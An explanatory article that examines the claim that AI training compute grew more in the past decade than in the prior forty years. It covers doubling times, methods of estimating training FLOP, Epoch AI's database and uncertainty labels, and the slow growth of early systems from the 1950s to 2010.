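# Growth in AI training compute: the past decade compared with the previous forty years

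## The claim and what it compares

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in the final training run of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Estimates exist for models dating back to the early 1950s. To convey how fast training compute has grown recently, people often say that it has grown more in the last ten years than in the forty years before them.

AI advances over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. The comparison matters because, if training compute now grows several times faster than it used to, the field's first half-century is a poor guide to the next few years.

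The claim is ambiguous, though. "Training compute" could mean the compute used to train the record-holding model, the compute used to train an ordinary well-known model, or the capacity of every AI chip on Earth. "Grew more" also has more than one meaning. In one sense, the claim would be true of nearly anything that doubles every few years. In another, it is much harder to meet, and a difference of about a month in the doubling time determines whether the real figures meet it.

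### Training runs and FLOP

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes. Each connection between nodes has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one node influences the next. Training sets these weights automatically. A computer runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. For today's models, it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and training compute is the total number of these operations.

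A training run is the whole process from the first example to the finished model. For general-purpose models it has two stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training then refines the model for its intended use. Epoch AI, the research organisation whose database supplies many of the figures on this subject, adds together the compute from both stages in its entry for each model. It leaves out earlier false starts and trial experiments because researchers generally don't report them, as it explained in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). The figure therefore understates the total compute a developer used to produce the model.

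The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), who heads AI at Microsoft, pictures a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. Writers often confuse the two, partly because "FLOPS" (the rate) and "FLOPs" (the count) look alike.

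Older sources often use the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national computing power, gives this as 86,400 petaFLOP, since a day has 86,400 seconds. That is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 10²⁰.

AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current wave of AI, trained for five to six days on two graphics cards. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) put the total at 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, though chips rarely reach their top speed in practice. At a third of that speed, the share OpenAI assumed for graphics chips, one H100 would complete AlexNet's training in about 25 minutes. The largest models of 2025 took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, by Suleyman's figure. At the same speed, one H100 would need about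 9,700 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, and a hundred thousand of them would need about five weeks.

### Orders of magnitude, doubling times and Moore's law

Analysts compare training compute using multiples, which they count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Differences are uninformative at this scale, because subtracting AlexNet's 5 × 10¹⁷ from 10²⁶ still leaves almost exactly 10²⁶. The 2025 models used about 200 million times as much compute as AlexNet, a bit over eight orders of magnitude.

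Charts of training compute almost always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each equal step upward multiplies the value by ten. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, a steeper line means faster growth, and a bend means the growth rate changed. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. On a linear axis, if AlexNet's bar were a millimetre tall, AlphaGo Zero's would be 300 metres, and everything before AlexNet would be too small to see. A linear axis also makes any exponential growth seem to have taken off recently, even if its rate never changed.

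There are three usual ways to state a steady pace, and it pays to be able to move between them. If compute multiplies by *m* each year, then

- it gains log₁₀ *m* orders of magnitude a year, and
- its doubling time in years is log₁₀ 2 ÷ log₁₀ *m*, or 0.301 ÷ log₁₀ *m*.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models, which it defines as the five largest, has grown 5× a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Ten years at that pace would multiply training compute by about ten million.

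| Doubling time | Yearly multiple | Orders of magnitude a year | Multiple over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41× | 0.15 | 32× |
| 20 months | 1.52× | 0.18 | 64× |
| 9 months | 2.5× | 0.40 | about 10,000× |
| 6 months | 4× | 0.60 | about 1 million× |
| 5.2 months | 5× | 0.70 | about 10 million× |
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | about 42 billion× |

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in growth. Over a decade, compute that doubles every 5.2 months grows about eight times as much as compute that doubles every 6 months.

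The 24-month row is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, based his original projection on five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's page on the law's origin, *1965*. He projected a doubling every year until 1975, when he revised the forecast to every two years.

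Moore's law describes chips, but it serves as the baseline for training compute because each generation of chips does more operations for the price. A laboratory that spent the same money and the same number of weeks on its biggest run every year would still get more operations out of it over time. Growth near the pace of Moore's law therefore suggests that better chips account for the increase. Much faster growth needs another explanation, such as more chips or longer runs.

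### Whose compute

In 2018, OpenAI focused on the compute used in the largest single training runs. It argued that this figure was more likely to track the capability of the best models than the speed of one chip or the size of the biggest data centre. Compute varies erratically from one record holder to the next, so analysts usually follow a small group of the largest models, called frontier models. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines these as the ten largest by training compute at the time of release, though Epoch uses the top five elsewhere, including in the growth rate above.

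Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations, cost over a million dollars to train (a threshold that rises with record training costs), has over a million monthly users, advanced the state of the art, or was historically important in a comparable way. Many models qualify for their ideas alone. The original transformer, introduced in 2017 and the basis of nearly all of today's language models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days by OpenAI's estimate. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used roughly 20,000 times as much. A trend line through notable models passes somewhere between the two. The category also has few models from the early decades, with 215 models from before 2010 in Epoch's database in June 2026 and 3,306 from after. The older entries come from textbooks and reviews, so they represent the models that later authors chose to include.

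These two quantities are easy to confuse. Suleyman writes that the training compute of frontier models has grown a trillion-fold since 2010, from 10¹⁴ FLOP to over 10²⁶. But AlexNet, trained on two graphics cards two years after his starting date, used 5,000 times his starting figure. His 10¹⁴ looks more like the compute for a small research model than for a record holder. Measured from AlexNet, the growth is 200 million-fold.

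The world's compute stock is the combined capacity of every AI chip in existence, whoever owns it and whatever it is currently used for. This capacity is a speed, measured in FLOP/s, and Epoch counts it in H100-equivalents. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million of them. A single training run uses only part of the stock, because engineers can split one job across only so many chips before the returns diminish, and because much of the stock is used for inference, which means running finished models for users. In 2018 OpenAI thought that inference took up most of the computing done with neural networks. The compute used in the largest run can therefore grow faster than the stock for a while, by taking a larger share of it, but not indefinitely.

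The three grow at different speeds. Compute grows 5× a year for frontier language models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1× a year since 2010 for the most notable models, and Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives about 3.3× a year since 2022 for the compute stock. These rates cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable, but ten years of growth at each would give factors of roughly 10 million, 1.3 million and 150,000. The stock of AI chips can't be compared with the previous forty years, because few researchers used even graphics chips for machine learning before 2012. A longer series would have to count general-purpose computers instead.

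### What "grew more" can mean

In a hypothetical field, the largest training run uses 1 unit of compute in year 0, and that amount doubles every two years, so the growth rate never increases. The largest run uses 1,048,576 units in year 40, after twenty doublings, and 33,554,432 units in year 50.

In absolute terms, a quantity that starts at one unit and doubles every two years adds about a million units in its first forty years and about 32.5 million in the next ten. The last ten years add thirty-one times as much as the first forty and account for 31/32 of the level in year 50. The growth rate is the same before and after year 40, and the comparison would give the same result for the decade ending in year 60 or year 90. Even a quantity that doubles only once in ten years adds more in the last decade than in the previous four: it goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, which adds 16 in the last decade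 and 15 in the four before it. The claim about training compute is therefore true in absolute terms, but it was just as true when compute grew at the pace of Moore's law, so it shows almost nothing about whether growth has sped up.

In the same imaginary field, compute grew 32-fold in the last ten years and about a million-fold in the forty before, so the claim is far from true if it compares multiples (the ratio reading). If it compares yearly pace (the rate reading), the two periods tie, because compute grew 1.41× a year throughout.

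To see what acceleration does, keep the first forty years as they are and shorten the doubling time in the last ten.

| Doubling time, first forty years | Doubling time, last ten | Multiple over the forty | Multiple over the ten | More added? | Larger multiple? | Faster pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 1.05 million× | 32× | yes | no | equal |
| 24 months | 12 months | 1.05 million× | 1,024× | yes | no | yes |
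| 24 months | 6 months | 1.05 million× | 1.05 million× | yes | equal | yes |
| 24 months | 5 months | 1.05 million× | 16.8 million× | yes | yes | yes |

Under the rate reading, the claim is true if training compute grew faster in the past decade than in the previous forty years. Under the ratio reading, compute must have multiplied by a larger factor in the decade than in the forty years. Because the earlier period is four times as long, this requires a doubling time less than a quarter of the earlier one. The doubling time must therefore be under six months if the earlier one was 24 months, or under five months if it was 20.

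Most people probably picture the ratio reading, because on a logarithmic chart "grew more" naturally means "climbed higher". This reading is also sensitive to the choice of dates. The table puts the change of pace at the exact start of the last ten years, but the change came between about 2010 and 2012. If the last decade is counted back from 2026, the earlier forty years already include several years of fast growth, so the last decade has more growth to exceed.

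### Where the comparison comes from

The contrast between a slow era and a fast one goes back to OpenAI's post of May 2018, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez. They estimated the compute behind about fifteen well-known results and fitted a line to the estimates. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a total increase of more than 300,000×. Doubling every two years would have produced a 7× increase over the same period.

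Those figures come from a later version of the post. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* preserves the original wording, which compared a doubling time of 3.5 months with an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law. The latter would have yielded a 12× increase. The 300,000× figure was the same in both versions, and most of the change in the contrast came from using a different doubling time for Moore's law.

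The 2018 post had no data from before 2012. OpenAI added earlier results in a 2019 addendum, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early neural network. OpenAI reported that compute doubled about every two years from 1959 to 2012, with little effect from the booms and slumps in AI funding, and every 3.4 months after that. MIT Technology Review's story of 11 November 2019 described the new pace as "more than seven times the previous rate", which matches the ratio of 24 months to 3.4 months, or 7.06.

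OpenAI was more cautious about its analysis than its readers were, and said that a strong conclusion was hard to draw from this data alone. It aimed to get the recent estimates right within a factor of two or three, and the older ones only within an order of magnitude. Later evidence has not supported the fast figure well. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which covered roughly ten times as many models, found that training compute doubled about every six months after 2010 and about every 20 months before then.

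OpenAI compared eras of 53 years and about six years, not forty and ten. The ten-and-forty wording has no known author. The closest attributed statement is a remark by the researcher Carl Shulman on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. Drawing on the study by Sevilla and colleagues, Shulman said that of all the orders of magnitude gained since 1952, a little more than half came in the 58 years to 2010 and the rest in the 13 years since, at four times the earlier pace.

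For a general audience, Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) described the same history as a doubling roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and roughly every six months since. The published pairs of doubling times give different results on the four-to-one test, even assuming the fast rate held for the whole decade. OpenAI's 24 and 3.4 months pass easily, and Our World in Data's 24 and 6 months come out exactly level. The 20 and 6 months of Sevilla and colleagues fail, because they imply growth by a factor of about one million over the ten years and 17 million over the forty. The last two pairs describe much the same data and differ in whether 20 months is rounded up to two years.

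## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Many developers don't publish the training compute of their models, so most of the figures behind these doubling times are estimates. Researchers either count the operations that the model's design requires or work out how many operations the chips could have done in the time they ran. OpenAI used both methods in 2018, and the European Commission (2025) describes both in its guidelines for companies that must check their models against the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act.

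### Counting the operations

A computer takes each training example through a neural network twice. In the forward pass, it works through the layers to produce an output. Each connection requires one multiplication (the input times the weight) and one addition (to a running sum), or two FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer works back from the error to find how to change each weight. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, which it needs for the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as much work as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. The backward pass therefore takes about four FLOP per connection, which brings the total for both passes to about six.

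Training compute is then 6 × connections × examples × epochs, where an epoch is one run through the whole dataset. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs on 1.2 million images, and a forward pass took about 0.75 billion multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition). That gives

1.2 × 10⁶ images × 90 epochs × 0.75 × 10⁹ multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI put the total slightly lower, at 0.0054 petaflop/s-days or 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, presumably because it calculated the total before rounding the inputs for publication. The "× 2" is easy to get wrong because some software counts a multiply-add as one operation. Epoch AI counts it as two because chip makers do so when they state peak speeds.

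For language models the formula gets simpler. These models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and use nearly every weight once per token. The number of connections is then about the same as the number of parameters, meaning the weights and the few other values that training sets. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens (counting repeats),

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

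Meta published the figures needed to test the rule on Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and that Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. That is about 80 million times AlexNet's total. The rule also works for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. It gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

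A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. The Chinese model Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, but its developers trained it on 36 trillion tokens. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts the model's training compute at 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is more than GPT-3's.

The rule of six needs adjusting for some designs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, so *N* has to be the number of active parameters. Image networks like AlexNet apply the same weight at many positions in the picture, so they have far more connections than parameters. Language models store a list of numbers for every token in their vocabulary, and these count as parameters even though looking them up takes no arithmetic. The effect is negligible for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B but matters for a small one. The original transformer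 had 213 million parameters and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens, so the rule gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI calculated the compute layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸. OpenAI's estimate, converted from petaflop/s-days, is 7.7 × 10¹⁸.

### Multiplying chips by time

If a paper says too little about the model or the data, the hardware may still give the answer:

training compute = number of chips × training time in seconds × peak speed in FLOP/s × utilisation.

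Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that the chips reach on average. AlexNet's two graphics cards were GTX 580s, each with a peak of 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s. OpenAI took the training time as 5.5 days, which is 475,200 seconds, and assumed 33% utilisation:

2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

The two estimates for AlexNet differ by 7%, but the methods don't always agree so closely. For a 2017 project in which a program searched for good network designs, OpenAI got 22 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 31 from the hardware. When Epoch AI compared the methods on several models, the largest gap was a factor of 1.7.

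Utilisation is usually the least certain part of the estimate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and outsiders can rarely see how much. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the part of its database documentation that covers these methods, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. Reported values range from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for LaMDA, a Google language model. OpenAI assumed 17% for older work on ordinary processors.

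The number format matters too, since a chip's peak speed is higher for less precise numbers. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one Nvidia V100 chip. Its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits, and that alone leaves its compute uncertain by a factor of four.

The hardware method can be far off, as one of the European Commission's examples shows. The model has one billion parameters and took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, the hardware method gives 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the rule of six, a model that small would need about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model in the Commission's list. More likely, utilisation was well below 50%, or the chips also did other work in those hours.

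This is why OpenAI and Epoch AI prefer to count operations when they can. Epoch AI also tried several programs that measure operations while a model trains, but found that they often over- or undercounted. It couldn't get a reliable total for the forward and backward passes from any of them.

### Epoch AI's database

By November 2026, Epoch AI's database had grown to over 3,700 models. It includes only models that are reliably documented, learn from data, and have actually been trained, so it leaves out purely theoretical designs, even influential ones.

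Most trend lines use only notable models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* says a model can qualify as notable by advancing the state of the art, which normally means having the best result on a recognised benchmark. A benchmark is a standard test, and it counts as recognised if it has at least 100 citations, ten or more submissions from three research groups, or a publication at a reputable peer-reviewed venue. Epoch staff can also add models at their discretion. The threshold of 5,000 citations is fairly new, as Sevilla and colleagues required only 1,000 in 2022.

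Each entry has a confidence label. Since June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90% confidence intervals.

| Label | True value probably within | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | a factor of 3 | the developer reports the compute, or only utilisation is unknown |
| Likely | a factor of 10 | the hardware is known, but the number format or another detail is not |
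| Speculative | a factor of 31 | training time and hardware are mostly guesswork |

Each entry has one confidence label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the least certain of the three determines the label. A model with well-documented compute can therefore have a low-confidence label because its dataset size is unknown.

Many entries have no compute figure. Of the 70 notable models from 2023 that were not just refinements of earlier ones, only 44 had one, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Developers could fix this without revealing much. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of pre-training disclosure, uses a standard that requires final-run compute to only one significant figure.

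### Models with undisclosed compute

Published information is least complete for the largest models, because several leading developers disclose neither parameter counts nor the amount of training data. Epoch AI estimates the compute of these models from whatever evidence it can find.

Some estimates are based on the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI estimated from this that the run used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and entered 3.4 × 10²⁵, which is close to the middle on a logarithmic scale. For Mistral Large, it combined the known training cost with a cloud provider's prices. Other estimates are based on evidence about the hardware. The figure for GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run.

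If neither is available, Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It takes models whose compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve to their scores on each benchmark. It then finds the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model being estimated, and takes the median over all the benchmarks. To check the method, Epoch AI applied it to models with known compute, leaving each one out of the fit in turn. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

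Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and labels the estimate "Speculative". It started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it thought had used 1–4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Sonnet 4 might have used more, and Opus 4 was a larger model, so Epoch AI guessed 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4 and suggested that it was on a similar scale to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. That comparison doesn't narrow the estimate much, because Epoch AI's figure for Grok-3 (4.6 × 10²⁶) is about seven times its figure for GPT-4.5 (6.4 × 10²⁵).

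Taken literally, the "Speculative" label means that Opus 4's training compute could be anywhere from 4.8 × 10²⁴ to 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That range runs from an eighth of Llama 3.1 405B's compute to nine times that of the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The label probably overstates the uncertainty here, since the guess about Opus 4 itself covers only a factor of four, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

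### What the figure leaves out

By convention, an estimate covers only the final training run, not the trial versions that came before it. How much this matters depends on the project. In the 2017 search for network designs, a program trained 12,800 candidate networks. Each took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than AlexNet, and together they took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI counted the total because the search was the purpose of the project. If researchers had tried the same 12,800 designs by hand and published the best one, the usual rule would have counted only the final run.

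Epoch AI's older guide includes fine-tuning (further training for a particular use) in a model's total compute, but its current documentation records fine-tuning in a separate column. The main figure for a model may therefore leave out much of its post-training. This omission was small when post-training was short, but it matters more for recent models that go through long reinforcement learning. In that process, the model writes many answers to a problem, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

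The compute for this stage isn't hard to estimate if the developer gives the details. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds up three parts. Generating the answers takes a forward pass, at two FLOP per parameter per token. Running them through a reference copy of the model takes another two, and updating the weights takes the usual six. The total is ten FLOP per parameter for each token generated, compared with six for each token processed in pre-training. Discarded answers also use compute, so if a model needs 50 attempts to solve a problem, *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) counts the forward passes for all 50.

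Some methods also need a second model to score the answers. *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own language models, includes in its compute estimate the 32 Nvidia B200 chips that ran a scoring model throughout each reinforcement-learning stage.

For the AI Act's threshold for the most capable models, the European Commission counts compute differently from Epoch AI. It includes fine-tuning and the compute that a developer uses to generate private training data. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. It excludes failed experiments, exploratory research and safety tests. One model can therefore have two correct totals, and a trend that mixed them would partly reflect the difference in counting rules.

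### Which errors can change a growth rate

OpenAI's compute estimates had a margin of error of a factor of two or three for models since 2012 and about ten for older ones, because early computers varied more and many papers left out the details of their equipment. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be within a factor of about two. Developers can make more accurate estimates from their own records, and the European Commission asks them to be accurate within 30%.

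Estimates can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. For a 2014 translation model, OpenAI lists inputs that multiply to 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP but gives the total as 7.3 × 10¹⁸.

An error that affects all models equally doesn't change the growth rate. If every figure were three times too high, the ratio between any two of them would still be right. Independent errors do little harm either when there are many models, because the high and low ones largely cancel out. But Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 models for 1952 to 2010, and some comparisons use just the first and last model of a period. In that case, an error at either end goes straight into the result:

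| Period | Estimated doubling time | Error in total growth | Range of true doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty years | 24 months | factor of 10 | 20.6 to 28.8 months |
| Ten years | 6 months | factor of 3 | 5.6 to 6.5 months |
| Ten years | 6 months | factor of 31 | 4.8 to 8.0 months |

A tenfold error in the compute estimate for one early model could account for nearly all of the difference between an early doubling time of 20 months and one of 24, which is enough to determine whether the ratio reading holds. None of these errors is nearly large enough to explain the difference in growth between the slow era and the fast one, so they would not overturn the rate reading.

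Errors that change over time are worse, because more data doesn't remove them. If utilisation rose from 25% to 50% while analysts assumed 33% throughout, they would miss a doubling of compute. If reinforcement learning's share of training has risen, leaving it out makes recent growth look slower than it was. Estimating compute from test scores makes growth look faster, because newer models get better results from the same compute and a curve fitted to older models therefore overestimates their compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this by fitting the curve only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family, and it doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

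Epoch AI and the European Commission both count an operation on low-precision numbers as one FLOP, the same as an operation on high-precision numbers. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold gain in efficiency to the move to less precise formats, so part of the growth in FLOP counts comes from operations that are less precise and less demanding.

The choice of models can also change the slope of a trend. Sevilla and colleagues point out that adding obscure models evenly across all periods would lower the line without changing its slope. But older obscure papers are harder to find than recent ones, so a bigger sample would add small models mostly towards the end of the slow era and make its doubling time slightly longer. For the years since 2010, they expected a bigger sample to shorten the doubling time, because the largest models had grown more slowly than the rest. Both changes would widen the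 gap between the two eras' doubling times.

Epoch AI's cost criterion probably works against that. It counts any model that cost over a million dollars to train as notable, and few if any early models could have qualified. The rule therefore adds expensive models to the recent end of the chart, with no comparable effect at the early end.

The choice of years can matter as much as the choice of models. OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months seems to reflect the years it covered more than its small sample of famous results. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months from a larger sample when they looked only at the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, the 2017 successor to AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's series had ended just after a handful of exceptionally large game-playing models.

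## Slow growth, 1950s to 2010

The usual figure for the slow era, a doubling about every 20 months, comes from a line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted to 19 systems. The line rises from 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952 to 2 × 10¹⁴ in 2010, nearly ten orders of magnitude. Its doubling time is 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. The paper's abstract rounds this to 20 months, while its conclusion gives 18. Over forty years, compute that doubles every 18 months grows about 17 times as much as compute that doubles every 21.3 months.

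Other ways of estimating the doubling time give similar results. When Sevilla and colleagues kept only the ten systems that had set a record for compute, they got 19.9 months. When they extended the period to 2011, which added seven systems, they got 19.6 months. OpenAI got about two years from a smaller set of results. Epoch AI's table of notable models, a larger and more recent sample, has compute estimates for 62 systems from before 2010, and an exponential trend fitted to all of them doubles every 20.5 months. The average growth rate over the whole period is therefore fairly well established, but growth was much less even than a single trend suggests.

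### Six early systems

The estimates below come from Epoch AI's table. The last column shows how long the training would take on a computer that does a million operations a second.

| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) | Time at a million operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | telling simple patterns apart | 6.9 × 10⁵ | 0.7 seconds |
| Neocognitron | 1980 | recognising characters | 2.7 × 10⁸ | 4.5 minutes |
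| NetTalk | 1987 | pronouncing English text | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 8 hours |
| Zip CNN | 1989 | reading handwritten digits | 1.5 × 10¹² | 17 days |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | playing backgammon | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 7 months |
| Viola–Jones detector | 2001 | finding faces in images | 6.3 × 10¹³ | 2 years |

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, first ran the perceptron as a program on an IBM 704 computer. According to *Mark I Perceptron*, a history of the project, the program learned in about 50 trials to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Learning in Artificial Intelligence* (Sejnowski, 2020) reports that a 704 cost $2 million and could do 12,000 multiplications a second. At that speed, the 690,000 operations in the table would take about a minute. Because digital computers of the 1950s were inefficient at this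 kind of arithmetic, Rosenblatt then built the perceptron as a separate machine, in which motors adjusted the weights by turning variable resistors.

Kunihiko Fukushima developed the neocognitron at the Japanese broadcaster NHK. It had several layers and could recognise characters even if they had shifted position. Sejnowski built NetTalk with Charles Rosenberg.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs built Zip CNN, an early convolutional network, the same type of image network as AlexNet. They trained it for three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 images of digits from handwritten postcodes. Epoch AI's figure for its training compute looks too high. LeCun's paper reports 64,660 connections and 23 passes through the images, so the rule of six gives 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure is 23 times larger, which suggests that Epoch AI counted the 23 passes twice.

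TD-Gammon, from IBM, learned by playing against itself. The Viola–Jones detector combined many simple tests of brightness and wasn't a neural network; Epoch AI lists it as "Decision tree (classification)". Its training took weeks on a single workstation.

### Why growth kept pace with Moore's law

Most researchers in this period trained each model on one ordinary computer and waited for faster ones. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) estimates that hardware improved about 50,000-fold over these decades, and finds that the computing needs of neural networks grew in proportion. Computing power per dollar improved about as fast as computing power per chip, so the cost of running a typical network stayed roughly the same.

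Specialised hardware could have broken this pattern, but it was a poor investment. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites an estimate that a new chip takes two to three years and typically $30–80 million to develop. During the slow era, the next generation of ordinary processors would soon overtake it. A few companies and laboratories still built specialised machines. Most of these, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited programs that followed logical rules, then the main approach to AI.

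Ordinary processors were also badly suited to neural networks. They ran instructions one at a time and fetched data from memory through a single channel, whereas a network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications that can be done at the same time. In 1990, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that most researchers simulated their networks on such computers, and that the limited speed kept the networks small. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* quotes them as evidence that hardware held the field back more than a lack of ideas did.

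Researchers also had little reason to think a much larger network would be worth the money. Rosenblatt warned in 1960 that adding connections would soon make the burden on a digital computer "excessive". In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single-layer perceptron couldn't learn some simple distinctions, and doubted that anyone would find a way to train networks with more layers. Many readers took the question as settled, according to Sejnowski, and the field was largely dormant until the 1980s. Even then, networks rarely had more than one layer between input and output, and nobody knew how well they would work at larger sizes. Statistical theory suggested they should fail because they had far too many weights for the amount of training data. They did better than the theory predicted, but no one could explain why.

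OpenAI attributes the slow growth to limits on how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to spend. *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019) puts more weight on the first. Many of the main ideas behind today's networks existed by the 1990s, but computers weren't fast enough to train large networks on realistic problems until the late 2000s.

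Two language models from June 2007 suggest that willingness to spend mattered a lot. Both calculated the probability of the next word from counts of word sequences. Their developers trained them on 400 and 1,500 processors, and Epoch AI puts their training compute at 7.7 × 10¹⁷ and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The larger figure is three times the compute used to train AlexNet five years later. An organisation with a large cluster and a reason to use it could already train models with far more compute than the trend.

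### A flat stretch and a faster one

AI has had several "winters", periods when disappointed funders withdrew. OpenAI concluded that they had little effect on training compute, but the data hardly support that for the 1970s. From 1967 to 1979, Epoch AI's table has a compute estimate for just one system, Fukushima's cognitron of 1975, and that estimate (5.2 × 10⁶ FLOP) is lower than those for several systems from around 1960. A gap like this would appear if researchers trained fewer models during a winter.

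Systems before and after the gap used similar amounts of training compute. Three systems from 1959 and 1960 used between 4.3 × 10⁸ and 7.2 × 10⁸ FLOP: a program that learned to play checkers, a program that read Morse code, and a later version of the perceptron. The 1986 network that popularised back-propagation, the method behind the backward pass, used 6.7 × 10⁸ FLOP. If compute had doubled every two years from 1960, a typical system in 1986 would have used about 8,000 times as much as one in 1960.

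In *The big freeze*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argued that the computing power available to an individual AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990 because, as funding fell, researchers used large gains in computer efficiency to buy cheaper machines, and more of them. The price of a typical research computer dropped from the equivalent of millions of dollars to a few thousand, according to *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later version of the argument. Prices then stopped falling, and from 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year.

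This is hard to reconcile with the stable costs that Thompson and colleagues describe, and the individual systems fit Moravec's account better. Their training compute was flat until the mid-1980s and then grew quickly. A trend line through the 39 systems from 1990 to 2009 in Epoch AI's table doubles about every 14 months, close to Moravec's yearly doubling.

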